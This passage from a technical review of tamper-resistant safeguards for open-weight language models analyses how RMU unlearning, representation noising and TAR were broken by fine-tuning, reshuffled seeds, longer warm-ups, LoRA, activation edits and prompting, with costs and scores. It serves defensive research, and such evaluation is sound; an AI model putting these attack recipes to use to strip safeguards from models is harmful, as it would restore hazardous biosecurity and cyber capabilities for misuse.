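| Fine-tuning, 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Removing activation directions | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Optimised prefix | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
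| Pruning | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| MMLU, no attack | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |

RMU ended with a higher hazardous score than DPO under every attack except reading from intermediate layers. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning shares the weaknesses of safety training, which may understate RMU's weakness given these figures. Fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples fully restored the hazardous score for all three models (RMU, DPO and NPO).

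I would not read much into the ranking, though, and the report's sources give several reasons for caution.

The DPO model had lost much more general ability than the RMU model before any attack, scoring 49.7% on MMLU against 57.1%, so attacks may have had less knowledge to recover. Łucki and colleagues also adapted the prefix attack specifically to RMU. They fine-tuned the RMU model on plain text but the other two on multiple-choice questions, which are closer to the format of the test.

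Łucki and colleagues trained the DPO model to refuse this exact subject, using questions that GPT-4 had written from the WMDP documents. Ordinary safety training, by contrast, barely affects WMDP scores, judging by the 70.5% that Tamirisa and colleagues measured for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The comparison suggests that refusal training aimed at the same subject lowers the score as much as RMU does, and that someone with the weights can undo either. RMU's remaining advantage is that it reduces general ability less.

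NPO resisted most of the attacks better than the other methods did, and Łucki and colleagues see "signs of deep unlearning" in it. But removing activation directions from the NPO model also lowered its MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%, so part of its apparent resistance may be damage to the model.

RMU did clearly better than DPO when Łucki and colleagues read answers from intermediate layers. They used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token, as if the model stopped there. Accuracy at the best layer was 31.8% for RMU, close to guessing, and 48.2% for DPO (56% in the text of the paper). The DPO model evidently works out many of the answers and then suppresses them near the end, while in the RMU model the computation fails early. This difference matters when an attacker can only watch the model run, but people who download the weights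 can also change them.

### Asking in a different way

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested whether an ordinary user could use prompts to extract knowledge suppressed by RMU or an older method called LLMU. In some trials they put five solved multiple-choice questions from another subject before the real one (five-shot prompting). In others they reworded or translated the question. They report that such changes can raise accuracy more than tenfold.

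That figure comes from LLMU. For the published RMU version of Zephyr, the most effective change on biosecurity was translating the questions into Hindi, which raised accuracy from 14.6% to 29.3%. On cybersecurity, the most effective change was adding five solved questions on professional law, which raised accuracy from 10.6% to 24.1%. Both final scores are roughly what guessing would yield. The starting scores are so low because Doshi and Stickland counted unanswered questions as wrong.

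Doshi and Stickland also report accuracy on just the questions that the model answered. In cybersecurity, it was 39.8% without the five solved questions in the prompt and 37.3% with them. Dividing overall accuracy by these figures suggests that the model answered about 27% of the questions without the examples and about 65% with them. The examples got it to answer more often, but its answers were no better. Its accuracy on answered questions was above the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that some knowledge survived, and Doshi and Stickland report a statistical test that supports this. But the five-shot result is weak evidence that prompting alone defeats RMU. Łucki and colleagues also gained little from translation, paraphrase and added examples.

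Doshi and Stickland's fine-tuning result is much stronger. They trained the unlearned Zephyr for 1,000 steps on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Its biosecurity score rose to 65.7%, against 66.3% for the original model, and its cybersecurity score rose to 41.1%, against 42.0%. They also applied RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct themselves, and after fine-tuning it scored 72.0% on biosecurity, one point above its original score. General web text is unlikely to have taught the models so much specialised knowledge, which answers the doubt about Łucki and colleagues' ten biology papers. Someone could also undo RMU by accident while adapting a model for an ordinary purpose.

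### Later versions of RMU

Łucki and colleagues judged noise injection inadequate for open-weight models and suggested combining activation control with methods closer to NPO. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) presents L-RMU, a variant of RMU aimed at attackers who relearn part of the forgotten material to recover the rest. Its developers divide that material at random into k parts and use the same division for unlearning and testing. The tests follow Deeb and Roger's protocol and cover every selection of some but not all of the parts, which gives 2ᵏ − 2 selections, or six when k is three.

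Partial relearning is a demanding test of one kind of attack, but L-RMU's developers ran it on their own method. Unlike partial relearning, the attacks that did the most damage to RMU, fine-tuning on general web text and removing a direction from the activations, don't require any of the forgotten material. Resistance to partial relearning would not by itself show that L-RMU withstands either attack.

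Researchers have kept testing the original RMU alongside other methods. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) covers RMU and five other methods, and concludes that they tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to destroy too much else. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) applies RMU and four other methods to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, and scores each by the most successful of several jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a safeguard). This is close to the standard Łucki and colleagues had proposed, under which unlearning fails if any method recovers a substantial part of the score without teaching the model the answers.

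## Why did representation noising fail when its own test was repeated?

Representation noising (RepNoise), introduced in May 2024, acts on every layer of a language model, whereas RMU, from a different group, altered activations at one layer. The RepNoise developers claimed that their defence resists fine-tuning, which the RMU developers did not claim for theirs, and published a defended checkpoint. In December 2024 Qi and colleagues reran the RepNoise developers' own test on that checkpoint with the training examples in a different order, and the defence failed in some runs.

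### Noise at every layer

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation noising prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs*, started from evidence that safety training leaves a model's harmful abilities in place and only routes around them. Their method needs two answers to each harmful question, one harmful and one safe. Training then minimises

L = L_stability + a·L_noise − b·L_ascent

where a and b set the weight of the last two terms. L_stability is the model's ordinary prediction error on harmless text, and keeping it low preserves general ability. L_ascent is the prediction error on the harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training pushes this error up. L_noise measures how far the model's activations on harmful answers are from random numbers drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.

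The program computes the last two terms at every layer and averages them. It leaves out the words of the question, which both answers share, so that the model can still understand a harmful request well enough to refuse it.

The idea is that activations that look like noise, whatever the harmful text, carry no information about that text. Later layers then have no basis for working out a fitting answer, and an attacker's fine-tuning has little to build on. Rosati and colleagues support this with a theorem that training is least likely to reach a harmful model when it starts from weights whose activations carry the least information about harmful input. But the proof uses a simplified model of training, leaves out a term that they concede might play a major role, and doesn't show how many steps an attacker would need, so the case for RepNoise rests on its experiments.

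### What the developers claimed

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Rosati and colleagues attacked it by fine-tuning it on harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, a dataset covering 14 kinds of harm, for one pass over 1,000 or 10,000 examples at three learning rates. A classifier then scored the model's answers to new questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Before the attack, the defended and undefended models both averaged 0.05. The table gives the averages after the attack.

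| Learning rate | Examples | Undefended | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

As Qi and colleagues summarise the claim, the model refuses over 90% of test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The table gives average harmfulness scores rather than refusal rates, so its figures don't correspond exactly to that claim.

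Both new terms in the loss seemed necessary, since the score after the last attack in the table was 0.71 without the noise term and 0.74 without the ascent term. General ability barely fell, with MMLU going from 46% to 45%, and the defended model learned harmless tasks as well as the original did. But it became more cautious, fully answering 71% of harmless prompts that sound unsafe, down from 88%.

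Rosati and colleagues also reported limits to the defence. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, about four times the highest in the table, brought the score to 0.74. So a high enough learning rate breaks it, and they warn against treating it as comprehensive.

They also report a failure that needed no high learning rate. They fine-tuned the defended model at 2 × 10⁻⁵, below every rate in the table, on 100 questions and answers based on HEx-PHI, a different set of harmful questions. The score reached 0.74, compared with 0.06 for the same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples. They concluded that RepNoise works only when the defender has examples from the attacker's domain. This looks at least as serious as the limit on learning rates, since attackers choose their own data. In the main test, the defence had trained on the same examples that the attack used, although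 the scores stayed low when they held some examples back.

### The same attack in a different order

Qi and colleagues kept the published checkpoint, the developers' code, the data, the settings and the classifier. They changed only the order of the fine-tuning examples, by switching on random shuffling, and ran each attack five times with different seeds. At learning rates of 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵, the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended model after the same fine-tuning.

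Qi and colleagues reproduced the published scores when they turned shuffling off, and those scores also fell within the range of the new runs. Rosati and colleagues had therefore reported their results correctly. But each published score came from one run, and other runs of the same attack gave very different scores.

Repeating the test with the original code would not have exposed the problem. That code presented the examples in a fixed order, so every repetition made the same updates to the weights. It also generated answers by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so the same weights gave the same answers. Removing randomness this way makes a result easy to reproduce, but it also makes a lucky result look stable.

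The order of the training examples can matter because each step starts from the weights left by the previous one. The learning rate also rose over the first tenth of the run and then fell, so an example near the beginning or end changed the weights less than one near the peak.

Rosati and colleagues reported a statistical test that found RepNoise's advantage significant at p < 0.001. Because they ran each setting only once, the test presumably compared the scores of individual answers. It could show that the difference between two particular fine-tuned models was real, but not whether another run of the attack would produce a similar model.

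In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with the SFT Trainer, a standard fine-tuning program from Hugging Face. The attacks succeeded more consistently, and the defended model was as vulnerable as the undefended one. The two programs also differed slightly in their optimisers and in which tokens counted towards the prediction error, so the experiment doesn't isolate one cause.

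The standard program doesn't always defeat RepNoise. Rosati and colleagues had used it for the attack with 100 BeaverTails examples, which failed, though that attack was much weaker. Still, an attacker would probably use a popular, well-tested program rather than code written for one paper, so the second experiment is more realistic.

Both experiments used learning rates and amounts of data at which Rosati and colleagues had reported that representation noising worked, so the result is a break even if only attacks within the stated budget count. Qi and colleagues also brought back harmful answers by fine-tuning on harmless data, and ran similar tests on TAR.

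### One attempt or five

Suppose an attack succeeds in 30% of runs, a figure chosen only for illustration. The probability that five independent runs all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

If an attack breaks a defence in 30% of runs, the chance of seeing at least one break in ten runs is about 97%. Researchers who run the attack only once have a 70% chance of seeing the defence hold, and they may then publish it as resistant.

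Someone who has downloaded the weights can repeat the attack as often as they like, test each result and keep the one that worked. Rosati and colleagues report that an attack with 10,000 examples takes 26 minutes on hardware that rents for about 1.40 Canadian dollars an hour, so five attempts would take a little over two hours and cost about three dollars. The 30% figure is relevant instead to an honest user who fine-tunes the model once and could lose the safeguard by accident.

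By the same arithmetic, a few failed attacks prove little, and a single failure rules out almost nothing. If an attack succeeds with probability p, then n runs in a row fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 45%, five runs in a row would still fail 5% of the time. To rule out a success rate above 10% with 95% confidence, a tester would need 29 failures in a row.

Qi and colleagues needed only one successful attack to break the defence, so five seeds were enough, but five failures would have been weak evidence that it was secure. Developers who report a single run can say only that an attack failed once. To support a claim of resistance, they would have to repeat the attack with the data in different orders, report the number of runs, and give the worst result as well as the average. Even then, they would have accounted only for chance variation in the attacks they thought to try.

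### What the developers already knew about seeds

Rosati (2024) posted *Representation Noising*, as the paper is also titled, in four versions between May and 30 October 2024. All four came before the December re-evaluation, so none is a reply to it. But the October version already reports that RepNoise is very sensitive to the random seed. An appendix gives these harmfulness scores:

| Attack | Seed 42 | Seed 7 | Seed 17 |
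|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 examples | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 examples | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 examples | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Two of the three seeds failed against the strongest attack. Rosati and colleagues used seed 42 in their main results. They say they left out averages over seeds because the method was so sensitive, and they acknowledge this as a limitation, but the main table doesn't show it. The appendix also contradicts itself, since its text says seed 17 resists the attacks at 8 × 10⁻⁵, while the table shows those attacks succeeding. The October version thanks Xiangyu Qi and Boyi Wei, the lead researchers on the re-evaluation, for useful discussions, so the two groups had already been in contact.

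The two sets of seeds probably varied different things. If the attack code had no randomness, a new seed could only have changed the training of the defence, so Rosati and colleagues would have compared three different defended models, whereas Qi and colleagues attacked one model five times. Variation between attacks on one published model is the more serious problem, because an attacker can keep the best run, while a developer can deal with variation between defended models by training several and publishing the best.

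A developer who picks the best of several models also has to test it against new attacks. The original experiments were weak in this respect because one of the attacks in the main table, with 10,000 examples at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵, was also used to choose the defence's settings. Rosati and colleagues chose those settings from a grid of 630 combinations. Small changes to the defence's own training greatly affected the results. Doubling its learning rate raised the score after the attack from 0.12 to 0.74, and a second pass through its data raised it to 0.78.

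Representation noising's developers write that they picked seed 42 at random and did not optimise for it. But they chose the other settings using that seed and an attack that always ran the same way. Such a search favours settings that happen to do well in that one run, so the winning score will tend to be too good. This may be a large part of why the published result did not hold up after reshuffling.

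Rosati and colleagues' explanation of how RepNoise works is also less well supported than it first appears. In the main text, they report that probes were significantly worse at telling harmful text from harmless text in a RepNoise model, but that was an earlier model trained with a weight called β set to 4. The main results used a β of 0.001. At that setting, the probes' average accuracy was 0.003 lower than for the undefended model, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.065). A model with β set to 4 scored 0.65 after the strongest attack in the main table.

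The model that withstood the original attack had lost almost none of the information the probes could detect, and the setting at which they detected a clear loss gave little protection. A model may recognise harmful text without being able to write it, so the probes can't show whether the defence removed the ability to write it. The evidence that the early layers matter is better. When Rosati and colleagues kept the first ten layers fixed during the defence's training, the resulting model offered no protection.

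The paper is also inconsistent about β, which multiplies the ascent term in the main formula but the noise term in the step-by-step algorithm. Anyone retraining RepNoise from the paper would have to guess which was meant, and because the method is so sensitive, a wrong guess could produce a much weaker defence. Qi and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking the published checkpoint.

Rosati and colleagues suggest that a wider search over settings and more defence data would improve RepNoise. They also suggest that adding noise to a compressed form of the activations might make its training less erratic. A wider search would have the same selection problem unless each candidate were tested against many differently ordered attacks. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes RepNoise as a defence that eliminates harmful information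 from a model's activations. It also cites an argument that current tests may overestimate how well such defences work.

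## How does tampering attack resistance training work, and what was first claimed for it?

Tamirisa and colleagues introduced tampering attack resistance (TAR) in August 2024. TAR makes the attack part of the training, whereas RepNoise's developers fine-tuned their model after training the defence to see whether it held. TAR's training program repeatedly fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, measures how unsafe it has become, and adjusts the weights the attack started from. Two other groups had already tried this approach on much smaller models.

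### Earlier defences that simulated fine-tuning

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted to release models that would be no easier to adapt to a harmful task than a model with random weights. An attacker would then gain nothing by downloading one. Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), has two nested loops. The inner loop fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for K steps. The outer loop then changes the weights from which the inner loop started, so as to reduce

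ℓ_desired − (1/K) Σ ℓ_harmful(k)

where ℓ_desired is the prediction error on a useful task and ℓ_harmful(k) is the error on the harmful task after k steps of the simulated attack. The minus sign means that training pushes the harmful-task error up. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a program judges starting weights by how well later training works from them. Researchers normally use it to find weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly, whereas Henderson and colleagues wanted weights from which it learns a particular task slowly.

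They tried MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies. The useful task was to identify a person's profession, and the "harmful" one was to identify their gender. They replaced all the pronouns with "they" or "their" because otherwise even a model with random weights reached over 90% accuracy from ten examples, which left almost nothing to block. Test attackers who could try 50 combinations of settings and train for up to 1,000 steps did about as well from random weights as from the MLAC model. MLAC needed only 16 simulated steps to achieve this. An older method, equivalent to MLAC without the inner loop, gave no apparent protection after fine-tuning.

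Henderson and colleagues presented this as a small demonstration. It covered attackers who have little data, but not those who have plenty and want to save computing time. MLAC and TAR both need examples of the harmful task, so developers can block only the uses they foresee.

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to image models. The method alternates between making simulated fine-tuning fail on a restricted kind of image and restoring the model's performance on its original task. Each simulated attack lasts 50 steps, with a randomly chosen learning rate and batch size. In the main experiment, the restricted images were CIFAR-10, small pictures in ten classes, on which guessing gives 10% accuracy. After 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, the defended classifier reached between 10.4% and 15.2%, depending on which layers the attack changed. A model trained from scratch reached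 62.7%, and the undefended classifier reached about 85% when the attack changed all its weights.

Those attacks used Momentum as the optimiser, the rule that converts measured errors into changes to the weights. Deng and colleagues then tried other optimisers. After 30 more passes through the data, accuracy rose to 75.6% with Adam and 78.8% with Adadelta, well above training from scratch. By their own definition, this is a partial success for the attacker, though they stress that it took about ten times the effort of training from scratch. But SOPHON had simulated Adam throughout its training, so a long enough attack partly overcame the defence even with an optimiser it had trained against.

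### Starting from an ordinary safeguard

TAR begins with a safeguard that doesn't itself have to resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used one they call Random Mapping. Like RMU, it replaces the model's internal representation of hazardous text with noise, but it assigns each token a random vector of its own and works at every layer. Training minimises

1 − |cos(h, r)|

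for tokens in the forget set, where h stands for a token's activations and r for its random vector. The cosine measures how closely the two line up, whatever their lengths. A second term, the ordinary prediction error on the retain set, protects other knowledge.

Random Mapping alone lowered the biosecurity score to 27.3%, but fine-tuning raised it to 59.4% on average, so nearly all of TAR's resistance must come from its second stage.

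### A 64-step attack in every update

The second stage makes 750 updates to the model. For each one, the program chooses a simulated attacker at random. There were six in biosecurity, which combined two learning rates with three choices of data: biology passages from the forget set, a separate collection of biology texts, or harmless text followed by forget-set passages. Each attacker changes all the model's weights for 64 steps at batch size 64, and so uses 4,096 examples. The outer loop then looks for weights that minimise

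λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

In this objective:

- θ stands for the weights that the developers will release, and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them.
- E is the average over the simulated attackers.
- L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked model is still safe.
- D_TR is the fifth of the forget data that the developers keep from the simulated attackers and use to measure safety.
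- L_retain measures damage to general ability on D_retain, a collection of harmless text.
- λ_TR and λ_retain set the balance between the two terms. Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 and 1 for hazardous knowledge.

The retain loss for a harmless text x is

L_retain = L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²

L_LM is the ordinary next-token prediction loss. The other term, much like the one in RMU, penalises differences between the model's activations and those it had at the start of the second stage, when its weights were θ₀.

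The objective measures safety at attack(θ), but the outer loop can change only θ, so it has to find a starting point from which the attack works poorly. To get more from each simulated attack, the program measures the safety loss at several points during the 64 steps. Measuring every four steps, for example, gives 16 measurements per attack. The average loss is low only if the model stays safe throughout. Even with these extra measurements, 750 updates with one attack each require 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning.

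### Skipping the derivatives of the attack

To improve θ, the program needs to know how a small change in the starting weights would affect safety after the attack. Suppose the attacker takes a single step with learning rate α on a loss A. The attacked weights are then θ′ = θ − α∇A(θ), and the chain rule gives the exact gradient of the safety loss with respect to θ:

(I − α∇²A(θ)) ∇L_TR(θ′)

∇L_TR(θ′) is the gradient of the safety loss at the attacked weights, and multiplying it by the identity matrix I leaves it unchanged. ∇²A(θ) contains the second derivatives of the attacker's loss, which describe how the attacker's step would change if it started from different weights. Each further attack step multiplies in another factor of this kind. For 64 steps and eight billion weights, the exact calculation is hardly practical.

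TAR leaves out the second derivatives by treating the attacker's total change to the weights as constant, so only ∇L_TR(θ′) remains. The program computes this gradient at the attacked weights, restores the original weights, and applies the gradient to them. SOPHON and first-order MAML, a simplified version of a well-known meta-learning method, use the same approximation. Deng and colleagues concede that it may make SOPHON less accurate.

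The missing term describes how a different starting point would change the attacker's path. Without it, each TAR update moves θ in a direction that would have made the attacked model safer if the attacker had repeated exactly the same weight changes. The update doesn't directly aim to make the attacker's steps less effective, so experiments have to test whether many such updates produce real resistance.

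### Why TAR maximises entropy

The obvious safety loss is the attacker's loss with the sign reversed, as in MLAC. A fine-tuning attacker minimises cross-entropy, which for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. Training the defence to maximise cross-entropy causes two problems.

One problem is that training can be unstable. Deng and colleagues show that the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a classifier's score for each class is the predicted probability minus the true one, so it is largest when the predictions are worst. A defence that drives the error up therefore keeps getting large gradients instead of settling down, and some of their training runs failed with invalid numbers. They switched to losses whose gradients shrink as the classifier gets worse at the restricted task.

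Tamirisa and colleagues found the other problem when they looked at the attacker's loss step by step. The model learned to make the loss spike during the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the loss stayed low at later steps. This raises the average over the attack but does little to stop an attacker who keeps going. Part of the reason may be that cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few enormous values can make up for many low ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because they saw the same pattern when they capped the loss. They report the effect mainly as an observation and don't fully explain its cause.

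So they maximised entropy instead, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they defended, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so each would then have a probability of 1/128,256 and

H_max = ln 128,256 ≈ 11.76

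A model that spreads its probability evenly over all tokens has a cross-entropy of 11.76 whichever token is correct. Since entropy can't exceed this value, a very good result early in the attack can't compensate for much worse ones later. The average reaches its maximum only if the probabilities are still even at every measured step. One of SOPHON's losses for classifiers also pushes the predictions towards equal probabilities.

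With entropy as the target, the simulated attacker's loss eventually stayed high for all 64 steps. The loss also stayed high when Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model for 1,000 steps on biology text they had not used in training. It stopped falling after about 200 steps and never went below 7. At a loss of 7, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e⁻⁷, or about 1 in 1,100. The same attack on a model defended with LLMU took fewer than 20 steps to reach a loss at which hazardous knowledge has often returned.

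In a talk posted in October 2024, Mantas Mazeika, speaking for Tamirisa and colleagues, said that Henderson and colleagues had inspired TAR. He called it "crazy and surprising" that the method worked on large language models.

### The claims made in 2024

Tamirisa and colleagues claimed in their 2024 abstract that adversaries "cannot remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", but later reduced the figure to hundreds. Their 2024 threat model allowed attackers 1,000 to 5,000 steps. The third version of the paper gives the following average scores, in percent. General accuracy is the MMLU score excluding the subjects closest to the hazardous one.

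| Domain | WMDP, undefended | WMDP, RMU after attacks | WMDP, TAR before attacks | WMDP, TAR after attacks | General accuracy, undefended → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 57.7 | 24.0 | 31.3 | 67.3 → 54.9 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.6 | 29.2 | 27.6 | 68.2 → 57.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 39.9 | 26.3 | 29.5 | 68.2 → 55.8 |

TAR kept average accuracy within about six points of the 25% expected from guessing. In biosecurity, the three other methods in the main comparison ended with about the same accuracy as RMU, between 57% and 60%. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 28 attacks in biosecurity and 24 in each of the other domains. By their count, TAR withstood 23 attacks in chemical security and 21 in cybersecurity, and its accuracy stayed near chance under almost all of those in biosecurity.

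The figure of 5,000 steps comes from two biosecurity attacks, which used a collection of hazardous biology text that was not part of TAR's training data. At batch size 64, each attack went through 320,000 examples, a little over half the collection. The other attacks lasted 1,000 steps. All of these attacks were long compared with the 64 steps that TAR simulates, and the unseen data made the two longest a fairly demanding test.

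In other respects the test attacks were close to the simulated ones. Of the 28 in biosecurity, 26 used one of the two learning rates that TAR had trained against, and the other two used a lower rate. None used a higher rate, although Rosati and colleagues had broken RepNoise just by raising it. Twenty of the attacks used the same collection of forget-set passages as some of the simulated attackers and differed from one another mostly in optimiser, schedule or batch size, so the 28 attacks were much less varied than one would expect from their number.

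Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted the two earlier methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. MLAC was unstable until they capped its loss, and attacks raised the resulting model's biosecurity score back up to 59.6%. SOPHON kept the score at 32.1%, but general accuracy fell to 27.2%, barely above guessing, which made the model useless. Both methods needed substantial changes to work on a large language model, and the comparison is weak evidence of how well their own developers could have adapted them.

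### What it cost

TAR lowered general accuracy by 10 to 12 points, or 24% to 29% of the undefended model's margin over random guessing. For biosecurity, RMU lowered it by 1.5 points. Tamirisa and colleagues call TAR's loss modest and compare it to the loss of accuracy in image classifiers trained to resist manipulated inputs. TAR's loss would probably be a strong reason for someone choosing an open-weight model to pick another one.

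They also checked whether an honest user could still fine-tune a TAR model. After 800 steps on economics texts, the biosecurity model's accuracy on economics questions rose from 56.7% to 64.2%, and its WMDP score stayed at 24.0%. This is encouraging, but they used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the lower rate in TAR's simulated biosecurity attacks. Some of the gain may also have been the recovery of ability that TAR had removed, which we can't check because they don't give the undefended model's score on the same questions.

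The results for refusal were much weaker. The simulated attackers fine-tune the model on harmful answers, and the safety loss is the direct preference optimisation loss, which is low when the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. Averaged over five test attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR, against 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. (The paper's text gives 61.7%, but its tables give 63.9%.) Before any attack, they succeeded 31.4% of the time with TAR and only 14.7% without it. TAR also scored lower on MT-Bench, a test of conversation graded by another language model, at 6.3 against 8.1. Tamirisa and colleagues say they did not prioritise success rates before tampering. Releasing such a model would still make misuse easier for everyone who doesn't fine-tune it, in return for reducing the success rate by less than nine percentage points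 for those who do.

### The weaknesses they reported

The most serious weakness in the 2024 paper is that TAR did not withstand LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. The two biosecurity attacks that used LoRA matched two full fine-tuning attacks on the list in data, learning rates, batch size and number of steps. All of TAR's simulated attackers changed the full set of weights.

Only two of the 28 attacks used LoRA, so they have little effect on the biosecurity average. Even if both had brought the score back to the undefended model's 70.5%, the other 26 would have averaged 28.3%, which fits the claim that most attacks failed. But LoRA is an obvious choice for an attacker because it needs less computing power. So the claim about thousands of steps was, at best, true only of full fine-tuning.

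Tamirisa and colleagues themselves reported the failure against LoRA and expected that later work could easily fix it by adding LoRA to the attacks simulated in training. They had already repaired an earlier version of TAR this way after a different attack broke it. They acknowledged that they had tested only attacks based on supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example texts, and that training larger models with TAR would take much more computation. They also thought attackers could eventually get around any such safeguard.

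## What did outside testing of TAR find, and what did its authors correct?

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) announced the first TAR models on 7 August 2024 and a replacement biosecurity model on 14 October in *tamper-resistance*, the public repository for TAR's code. That December, Qi and colleagues published tests of both biosecurity checkpoints in the same paper as their tests of RepNoise. They repeatedly raised the WMDP biosecurity score above 60% and found that the defended models often wrote nonsense. Tamirisa and colleagues have since corrected two faults in their experiments and now claim that TAR resists hundreds of fine-tuning steps, rather than thousands.

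Qi and colleagues tested only biosecurity models because TAR's developers had not published a checkpoint for chemical security or cybersecurity. They ran most of their tests on the October checkpoint because the developers asked them to.

### The same attacks with different seeds

Qi and colleagues ran three of the attacks listed in the TAR paper five times each on the October checkpoint, using TAR's code. Each attack fine-tuned all the weights for 1,000 steps on biology passages from the forget set, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The table gives WMDP biosecurity scores in percent.

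| Batch size | Warm-up | Score first reported | Highest score in five reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | None | Near guessing | Over 60 |
| 64 | None | About 45 | Over 60 |
| 64 | 30 steps | Near guessing | Over 60 |

In their tests, the undefended model scored 71.1% and the October checkpoint scored 28.1%, so an attack that reaches 60% has recovered about three-quarters of the score lost to TAR. The scores first reported all fell within the range of the reruns, so chance may explain why one attack had looked partly successful and the other two had looked like failures.

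The reruns don't repeat the original experiment exactly, because the published figures apparently describe the August checkpoint, not the October one. Tamirisa and colleagues first reported a score of 24.0% before any attack, the same score Qi and colleagues measured for the August checkpoint. In principle the October checkpoint could be easier to attack, but that would hardly help the case for TAR, since its developers had asked people to use that checkpoint for evaluations.

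RepNoise's attack code had shuffling switched off. Tamirisa and colleagues had switched it on in TAR's code, but Qi and colleagues found that Accelerate, the library that code uses to spread training over several processors, may have cancelled the shuffling. Accelerate could put the examples back in their stored order or replace the user's seed with a default one. Qi and colleagues avoided the problem by shuffling the examples before passing them to the library.

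If the library had fixed the order, many of the 20 original attacks that used these passages presumably went through them in the same sequence. TAR's attack code also drew on only 6,046 passages, so 1,000 steps at batch size 64 went through all of them more than ten times.

Zhang's MIT master's thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), reports the same inconsistency. Zhang attacked TAR with full fine-tuning and with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family that includes LoRA, and found that the same attack could succeed from some initialisations and fail from others. Full fine-tuning always starts from the released weights, so there "initialisations" presumably means random seeds. LoRA runs can also differ in their starting point, because LoRA initialises one of its two added matrices randomly.

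Zhang still found that TAR made models harder to tamper with than models without safeguards. But Zhang calls the inconsistency a critical security risk.

### A longer warm-up and a standard training program

Qi and colleagues then adjusted the third attack in the table so that it succeeded consistently. The original version raised the learning rate over 30 steps and then held it constant. The new version raised it over 100 steps and then lowered it along a cosine curve. They chose the slower increase after noticing that TAR makes the first few updates extremely large, which can make an attack fail. The data, optimiser, batch size, number of steps and peak learning rate stayed the same. They estimate that the new version takes the same amount of compute as the original, about 8.8 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations.

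This is an ordinary way to fine-tune a model. Rosati and colleagues used the same kind of schedule in their attacks on RepNoise, so an attacker could have chosen it without knowing anything about TAR. The original 28 attacks also varied the schedule but didn't include this combination.

Qi and colleagues also replaced TAR's own training code with Hugging Face's SFT Trainer, the standard program they had used against RepNoise. This generally made the attacks more stable and successful, and further improved the attack with the longer warm-up. With that warm-up, even fine-tuning on harmless biology text from the retain set largely restored the biosecurity score. For some settings and seeds, the attacks also raised the October checkpoint's scores in chemical security and cybersecurity.

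They confirmed that LoRA largely breaks TAR, as Tamirisa and colleagues had already reported. By their estimate, the LoRA attack took about a fifth less computation than full fine-tuning with the same settings. They regard this as a possible security failure that the original claims didn't emphasise.

All these attacks lasted 1,000 steps, well within the 5,000 that Tamirisa and colleagues claimed at the time, and four came directly from the developers' list. The result therefore breaks the original claim even on a strict reading of the stated budget. It is less clear how useful the tampered models would have been to an attacker, because Qi and colleagues scored them on multiple-choice questions, not written answers.

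### A weakness that needed no tampering

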